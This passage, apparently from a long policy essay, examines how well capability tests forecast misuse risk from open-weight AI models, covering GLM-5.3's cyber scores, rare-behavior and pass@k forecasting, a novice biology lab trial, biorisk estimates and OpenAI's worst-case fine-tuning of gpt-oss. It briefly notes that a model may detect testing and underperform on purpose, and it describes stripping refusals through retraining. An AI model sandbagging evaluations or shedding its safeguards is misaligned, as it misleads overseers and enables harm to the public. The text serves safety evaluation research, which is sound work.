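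In all of these cases the model finishes more attacks than the simple formula predicts, so the formula is a poor basis for reassurance. Recovering from errors is especially important because it raises completion from 11% to 66% even when the model's first try at each step is no better. A developer could therefore make a model much better at long attacks by training it to notice and correct its mistakes in ordinary programming.

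The formula can also overestimate what a model can do now and still hide a coming jump. Suppose a model attempts a ten-step attack and succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the steps but only 5% of the time at the tenth. Its average success rate per step is about 90%, from which the simple formula would predict a completion rate of 33%, but the model actually completes fewer than 5% of attacks. If further training raises the weak step to 90%, the completion rate jumps to 82%. A forecaster who tracked only the average would not anticipate this jump.

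Attackers can also repeat the whole attack. If each attempt has an 11% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success. Someone running a downloaded model pays only for the computing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that language models given many tries often produce at least one correct answer to a complex task. A test that allows one attempt can therefore greatly understate what a user would get by trying repeatedly.

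### When gains come from post-training

Two models built on the same base model share its parameter count, training text and pretraining compute, so a scaling law gives the same forecast for both, even if their post-training is very different. A threshold in the base model's loss, like the kind researchers found on exam questions in 2024, would not distinguish them either.

A developer could test a new form of post-training on a small model first, but the result may not hold for larger ones. In an experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and it helped only once training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP. Asking models to write out their reasoning also began to help at about that scale. A developer that had tested either method only on small models would have concluded that it didn't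 work.

Post-training can also cause larger jumps than extra compute. Google DeepMind's researchers suggest that progress might look less continuous if we account for new post-training methods and the software that lets a model use tools. They also point out that companies adopt such methods deliberately. A company therefore at least knows when its old test results may have stopped applying.

### GLM-5.3 and its delayed weights

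In August 2026, the cyber skills of GLM-5.3 surprised its developer, Z.ai, which later co-wrote the open-weight risk framework by Tse and colleagues. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai trained it for longer and on more varied tasks, and reports that cyber capability developed "faster than we expected" as this training increased. Z.ai itself measured all the scores below.

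| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering known bugs in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Progress toward exploiting bugs in Chrome's V8 engine | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Working exploits, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Working exploits, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.2 already scored well above zero, so this capability isn't emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, although Z.ai calls it that. Z.ai misjudged how fast an existing ability would grow. If it had used the 50% threshold from the previous section's worked example, GLM-5.2 would have been far below the threshold on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 above it, though both share the same base model.

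The CyberGym scores suggest that a forecaster could have predicted GLM-5.3's result on that benchmark and still missed the change in its ability to turn bugs into attacks, which the other two benchmarks measure. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by an Italian technology firm, lists public leaderboard scores of 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1. If we convert the scores to log-odds and assume that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 by as much as GLM-5.2 improved on GLM-5.1, the forecast for GLM-5.3 is 84%, almost exactly what Z.ai reported. However, we made this calculation in hindsight, and the leaderboard may have used different settings from Z.ai's own tests.

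Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on August 14 and held back the weights for about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company attributed the delay to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. These included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, Z.ai's partner on a later framework, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

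Z.ai published the weights on August 28. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the license as close to the permissive MIT license, with one significant exception. A company that runs models for other people must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. This clause might stop a large cloud company from offering the model carelessly, but it doesn't apply to smaller hosts or to someone who runs a private copy.

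Z.ai has given little public evidence of what the two-week delay achieved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that vetted security partners took part in the safety evaluation. In early September the model card still had no results from that work, including how often the model refused harmful requests, how easily someone could remove the refusals, or what the partners found. The card's CyberGym and ExploitBench scores were the same as those announced on August 14, so they don't show whether the safety work changed the model's cyber ability. Cornelißen likewise concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

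Little outside evidence supported the cyber scores, either. Reuters noted at the launch that nobody had independently verified them, and noze found no entry for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym's leaderboard four days later. KrASIA reports that the model came second on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects. That result supports Z.ai's claims about coding, but the test doesn't measure how well the model attacks systems.

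### How far the remedies reach

A developer can sometimes make a hidden ability appear early by fine-tuning a small model on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open-weight models. The checkpoints with 3 billion parameters scored near chance on four tests when the researchers simply prompted them. After fine-tuning on examples of a test, models began to succeed earlier, at a higher loss, and more examples moved that point earlier still. The researchers described the pattern with this formula:

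E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which a model begins to beat chance after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and C are fitted numbers. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction of when a model will succeed without fine-tuning.

All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the loss at which larger models began to succeed. When the researchers used only earlier checkpoints, they could still predict success at 4.3 times the checkpoints' compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K arithmetic, 2.3 times on CoLA, a grammar test, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. This is useful progress on a problem that had no working method, but the planned model in the previous section's worked example used 100 times the compute of the largest model tested.

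An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the Llama 2 series would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to test this on. The predicted point was only 0.15 nats below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss, yet reaching it would take a model more than four times as large.

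As with hints, the examples needed to use this method on a dangerous task may themselves be hazardous. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. It also predicts when an ability will begin to appear, but not how strong it will become. For an open-weight release, though, the fine-tuned small model is itself evidence, because if it can do the task, people who download a similar model could fine-tune their copies to do it too.

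Finer-grained scoring lets a developer measure progress before a model completes any attacks. ExploitBench has 16 levels of progress, from crashing the program toward full control, so GLM-5.2's score of 24.4% reflected partial progress that a count of finished exploits might have missed. But according to noze, the share of recorded successes that used the intended vulnerability ranged from 36.4% to 83.1%, depending on the model. A success through some other bug may be just as dangerous, but it makes the score harder to interpret as skill at a particular task. The developer must also estimate the chance of finishing from partial progress, and the ten-step example shows how much that estimate depends on recovery and on weak steps.

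Running more attempts helps for the same reason as adding test questions, but it can cost too much. A model that completes an attack in one of every 1,000 attempts would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of completing at least one. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that each attempt costs $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model, so 3,000 attempts would cost $9 million to $15 million. A small model would be cheaper to run, but the cost would still limit how many tests a developer could repeat.

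The most dependable remedy is to test again after every material change in training. These tests detect a new ability only after training has produced it, too late to guide choices such as filtering the original data. They can still be done before publication. Z.ai, for example, measured GLM-5.3's cyber skills and held back the weights. A rule that required new tests only for a new base model would not have applied to GLM-5.3.

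Outside testers have less time. On July 8, 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released 22 days earlier. CAISI judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Just over five weeks later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model and scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

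## What partial tests show about harm

Testers with a few weeks and a limited budget can rarely attempt a dangerous task more than a few hundred times, so a developer has to extrapolate to the thousands of attempts that people with the weights might make. The developer then has to work out what the model would help real people do, how many of them would try, and how much damage they would cause.

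### Zero successes in 300 attempts

Suppose that testers ask a model to complete an attack 300 times and it fails every time. They might conclude that it can't do it, but a model that succeeds once in every 100 attempts would still fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say that 300 straight failures put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

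1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this formula to four possible success rates.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 300 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 10% |

A model with a 0.01% success rate would almost always fail all of 300 attempts, but would more likely than not succeed at least once in 10,000. Testers would need to see about 30,000 failures in a row to rule out a 0.01% success rate with 95% confidence.

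The average rate also doesn't show which prompts produce the harmful answers. If a model gives harmful help in 0.01% of conversations, every prompt might work once in 10,000 tries, or one prompt in 10,000 might work every time. The second case is worse once the weights are public, because anyone who finds such a prompt can share it.

### Extrapolating to thousands of attempts

Testers can learn more from failed attempts to elicit harmful answers if they measure how close each attempt came to success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by estimating the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny. They then forecast how likely the most effective query in a much larger collection would be to produce one.

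They first convert each query's probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line through them:

ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b

Here ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, and a and b are fitted numbers. Extending the line to a larger n gives a forecast for queries nobody has tried yet. The researchers chose this line because, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of a few known patterns.

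The danger can grow quickly with the number of queries. Suppose the best of 100 queries works once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. If p is this success rate, −ln p has shrunk by a third with a tenfold increase in queries. If that trend continues, the best of 100,000 queries would work about 1.7% of the time, far more often than any query in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that asked Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the success probability of the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been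 very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which saved computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained the keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time. All of the forecasts depend on later queries resembling those in the test, but real attackers change their approach when something fails. The forecasts also cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

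These experiments mostly measure how often a model complies with requests it was trained to refuse, so the forecast no longer applies once someone removes the refusals from an open-weight model. The method might be more useful for tasks that a model attempts but usually fails, but Jones and colleagues did not test it on those.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, do study such tasks. They predict the share of a set of problems that a model will solve within k attempts at each (pass@k). The average success rate isn't enough to predict this. A model that succeeds 1% of the time on every problem will solve about 95% of them within 300 attempts. A model that always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the others has the same average, but will still solve only 1%.

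The researchers therefore estimate how success rates vary across problems. They assume the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They also allocate more attempts to the problems the model has solved least often, because the hardest problems largely determine the results over many attempts.

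To check their predictions, they used records of 10,000 attempts at each of more than 100 problems in mathematics, programming and eliciting harmful answers. Their method came closest to the true results when they used small samples to predict success within up to 1,000 attempts. A common alternative, which fits a straight line on logarithmic axes, often predicted that the model would solve more than 100% of the problems.

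In a simulation with 64 invented problems and 256 attempts in total, the newer method's typical error at 1,000 attempts was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 points for an older method that spread its attempts evenly. This was an easy case because the simulation drew the success rates from a beta distribution, as the newer method assumes.

Kazdan and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. This assumption fails when a model reads an error message and repairs its code, or when an attacker learns from each refusal. Their forecasts could therefore be too low for the users who matter most. They also could not check success rates below one in 10,000, and they point out that large developers have to predict what happens over far more than 10,000 attempts. When a model has never solved a problem, the estimate depends mostly on the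 fitted curve, and only more attempts can show whether the problem is impossible for the model or just very hard.

### What each kind of test leaves out

Even an exact success rate on a test may be a poor measure of a model's ability. Kearns describes how a model can score well because it saw the questions during training, and how mistakes in the answer key distort scores. Small changes, such as rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can also shift a score drastically.

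Written tests have another weakness as a measure of danger. Experts write biology questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Written tests also don't measure the steady hands, clean technique and weeks of patience that an experiment requires.

Simulated networks come closer to a real attack because the model has to act. They are still easier in some ways, since their designers make sure that the attack can be completed, and there may be no defenders, as in the British and American tests of Kimi K3. The model also does not have to choose a victim, profit from the intrusion or avoid arrest. But testers make the task harder than a real attack when they limit the model's budget, and they usually give it no help from a skilled person.

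Laboratory trials include people doing the physical work, but organizers normally supply the equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The models tested may also be out of date by the time a trial ends.

A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with a real user. If it refused more often or performed below its ability, the developer would record a lower score than an attacker could get.

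### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

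The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

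Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The other measures were somewhat more favorable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

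The researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. This is reasonable evidence of modest uplift, but the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, and the range includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI.

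The trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The rate they observed in the internet group was much lower, which gave the trial only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

How participants used the models may help explain why strong written answers didn't lead to more finished work. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

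We can conclude little about later models from this trial. A newer model that gets DNA sequences right would remove one of the main obstacles, and people are becoming more practiced at using AI. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. They tested separate tasks, and they didn't test models fine-tuned for the work, which a hostile user of open weights might create.

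### From ability to expected harm

A capability test measures at most one part of the risk. For cyber attacks, a simple version of the whole calculation is:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 1,000 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the loss rises to $150 million. If it also lets each criminal make 50 attempts instead of ten, the loss rises to $750 million. Most of that increase comes from the number of attempts, which the capability test didn't measure.

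*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds a more detailed version of this calculation. It uses benchmark scores to estimate an attacker's chance of success at each stage of an attack, the number of attackers, and the economic damage from each success. It then combines these estimates in a network of linked probabilities to calculate an expected yearly loss. The researchers can also estimate the loss if a model reached the highest possible scores on the benchmarks.

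When an attack needs several techniques, the network multiplies their chances of success. Its designers acknowledge that it can't calculate how success at one stage changes the chance of success at another. The ten-step example in the previous section shows how much that dependence can matter. The choice of benchmarks is another weakness, because a model that already has the top score on all of them can still get better at real attacks.

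For biology, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, traces one path from a model's ability to expected deaths. He considers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who release a virus that causes an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths. His calculation has six parts:

- the number of people at each level of scientific training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
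- the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He then imagines a future AI system that lets an additional 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps people plan an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed his work and gave their own estimates. All figures below assume no new safeguards, and the ranges in parentheses are 90% ranges.

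| Estimate | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

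In Righetti's central estimate, the number of people able to make such a virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people have less training than biologists with doctorates, and he assumes that they are less likely to attempt an attack. A developer that assumed risk grows as much as the number of capable people would overestimate the increase in risk. But Righetti leaves out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax, so the total biological risk could be higher than his estimate.

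### What experts estimate

Forecasters can also estimate the final risk directly instead of multiplying the parts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

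The median expert gave a 0.3% chance. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Oddly, success on a written test raised the estimate more than a widespread practical ability did. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that people struggle to give consistent estimates for such unfamiliar events.

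With safeguards, the 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4%, close to where it started. The safeguards included strong defenses against attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, a legal requirement for companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders, and a requirement that developers keep the weights of frontier models closed. The experts judged these measures as a package, so their estimate doesn't indicate how much safety would remain if a developer published the weights. DNA screening would still work, but the defenses inside the model might not.

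Most of the experts surveyed expected AI to match the best virologists on the test only after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial also had access to o3, yet its members completed the core tasks no more often than the other participants. A developer that relied on the experts' answers would have raised its risk estimate fivefold because of the written test, then learned from the laboratory trial that the test had probably overstated how much the model helped novices.

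The institute also surveyed 77 people about the trial itself. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closer, with 8% and 16%, but the groups were too small to show that superforecasters are generally better at this. In these two surveys, people expected AI to pass a difficult test later than it did and to help novices in the laboratory more than it did.

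Experts disagreed widely about the overall risk. In the second survey, they estimated the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the experts gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The median is therefore a poor guide to what any particular expert believes.

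Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, and people can converge without becoming more accurate.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a stronger result from newer models would change their estimates. If 25% of an AI group and 5% of an internet group completed the core tasks, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would thus roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker still has to want to cause an epidemic, obtain the materials and escape notice. The median forecaster expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a repeat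 of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### The objection of false precision

Critics argue that such figures make guesses seem more reliable than they are. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of published research, found that studies of the subject were at an early stage and often speculative. Major biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check a forecaster's record on them. Righetti acknowledges that experts on nuclear terrorism have used similar models and reached very different conclusions.

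Multiplying uncertain numbers increases the uncertainty. If a calculation has four independent parts, and each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product is about as likely to be wrong by a factor of nine as each part is to be wrong by a factor of three. If all four parts were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 81. Publishing only the central estimate would hide this uncertainty.

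The usual reply is that a developer's decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose a developer values the benefits of publishing a model at $1 billion and believes a major outbreak would cause $1 trillion in damage. If it weighs expected costs and benefits equally and publishes, it is acting as though the release raises the chance of an outbreak by less than 0.1 percentage points. Refusing to write down a probability leaves that assumption in place and makes it harder for others to challenge.

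This reply is sound, but it doesn't make any particular estimate accurate. A developer should at least state the range of its estimate, explain the reasoning behind each part, and check whether any value in the range would change the decision. It may also find that experts agree more about the change in risk than about the level of risk. The top of Righetti's range for the yearly risk without the AI system is 70 times the bottom, yet he and his reviewers estimated that the system would multiply the risk by six or seven. However, his reviewers could see his model when they gave their figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

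## Testing what others could turn the weights into

Capability tests normally measure a model as its developer built it, but people who download the weights can retrain it, connect it to new tools or combine it with other models. A developer can estimate the most dangerous version they could make by using worst-case fine-tuning before release, which means training the model to be as good as possible at harmful tasks and then testing the result. OpenAI published a detailed account of such an experiment when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

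### Why the released model's score is a lower bound

Let S(m) be a model's true success rate at a dangerous task after some modification m, such as further training, a web browser or both. An attacker wants the highest success rate within reach:

W(B, t) = the largest S(m) among modifications that cost at most B and use methods known at time t

Leaving the model unmodified costs nothing, so W can't be lower than the released model's success rate. W also can't fall as budgets grow or researchers publish new methods, because the old modifications remain available. A developer that tries 20 modifications and reports the highest success rate gets closer to W, but someone else may find a better modification. Despite its name, worst-case fine-tuning therefore gives only a lower bound on W, though usually a much tighter one than an ordinary test gives.

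Refusals can make an ordinary capability test nearly useless, because a model that refuses every question about biological weapons scores zero however much relevant knowledge its weights contain. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to increase the resources this takes. They also note that people can accidentally bring out harmful behavior when fine-tuning a model for ordinary work.

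### OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI planned to publish. They also asked whether the modified model would be more capable than models people could already get. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

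The researchers studied biology and cyberattacks. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that modest retraining wouldn't change this.

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering requests it had been trained to refuse. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version for biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges. These are puzzles where the player has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI described the training only in general terms and did not release the retrained models.

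The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both subjects. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines this threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. If the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it would presumably be below High as well. The researchers also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not retrain them.

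### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues show their scores in charts, so the models' percentages below come from an unofficial summary, Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fit the study's written account of these three tests, but the summary contradicts the study on a fourth, so its figures need some caution. The bottom row gives OpenAI's own benchmarks for human experts.

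| Model | Written questions about biological threats | Finding errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with browsing | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with browsing and biology training | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
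| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The score on written questions rose from zero to 62.5% once the model stopped refusing. The model already had most of the knowledge needed to answer them, but testing the released version would not have revealed it. On the two troubleshooting tests, where refusals weren't a problem, all the retraining raised scores by less than three percentage points.

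Wallace and colleagues report that the fully retrained model trailed o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and beat it by one point on the fourth, which covers practical know-how that people rarely write down. SecureBio ran four more tests and found the two models about equal on average. "Below o3" therefore fairly describes OpenAI's tests as a group, but not every result.

Retrained gpt-oss was generally slightly better at biology than the other open-weight models. It clearly beat the other three on TroubleshootingBench, but on the written questions the differences were within the margin of error. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The other open models would probably have done better if the researchers had retrained them too, so the comparison may overstate gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing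 gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier.

Before release, OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that halving. The researchers thought this hinted that an attacker might gain little by restoring the removed data, but they didn't test this. Casper and colleagues point to other experiments where filtering did reduce dangerous knowledge significantly, so the effect may depend on how the data is filtered.

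### Results in cyber attack

Retraining helped less with cyberattacks. The researchers held back the professional-level challenges for the final test, and the retrained model's score on them was slightly higher than the original's, but within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3.

The team also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four points. Web browsing didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

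An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's success over repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching copies of open-source software in private, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

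Five harder tests required the model to carry out a whole operation in a simulated network. Every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each test, which is too few to rule out success rates below about 10%.

### The release decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the experiments and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either subject, even after retraining. OpenAI published the weights and, on August 5, 2025, the study, in which Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They describe the tests as one part of a broader judgment, alongside safeguards and how attacks might happen. The experiment was much more useful than one run after release, because a bad result could presumably have delayed or stopped the release.

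### What one team's attempt can establish

The argument for release depends on three assumptions that are open to doubt: that o3 is safely below the High threshold, that the tests measure what matters for a real attack, and that the retraining comes close to the best an attacker could do.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's method and pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert benchmarks on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. Much of the case that o3 was below High therefore rested on the fourth test, ProtocolQA. o3 also fell short of experts on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added later.

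ProtocolQA has 108 questions. If we treat each as a single pass or fail, chance could move a score of 28% by eight or nine points in either direction. Even the top of that range is well short of the experts' 54%, so chance is unlikely to explain why retrained gpt-oss scored below them. But it could easily explain the model's four-point lead over DeepSeek R1-0528.

The retraining may also have fallen short of W because, as Wallace and colleagues say, their training sets were small and incomplete and the software around the model was simple. Other researchers had got better results from systems that break a job into parts and track progress. An attacker could also combine gpt-oss with other models, which might partly make up for its inability to read laboratory images.

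On the other hand, few attackers have OpenAI's training software, specialist data and staff, so the experiment probably overestimates what a typical criminal could achieve by retraining the model in 2025. But it isn't safe to base the estimate on a typical attacker's skill, because one capable group could upload its retrained weights for everyone else to use.

A more serious problem for the conclusion is that the experiment used the methods of mid-2025, while people will be able to download gpt-oss for years. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. They reasoned that further cyber training would therefore add little, which was true of the training they tried. But a better general method for teaching models to finish long tasks could fix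 these weaknesses without using any cyber material.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to critique the method before release. They first saw a draft of the study with preliminary results from a retrained o4-mini, and OpenAI then used their advice in its experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI says it received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

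OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of the advice. It gave the model more practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, added a troubleshooting test whose answers weren't online, and reported refusals separately from wrong answers. It did not follow a recommendation to apply stronger surrounding software to every test, because it expected little further gain. It also rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its threshold assessment, arguing that no other test gave the same information.

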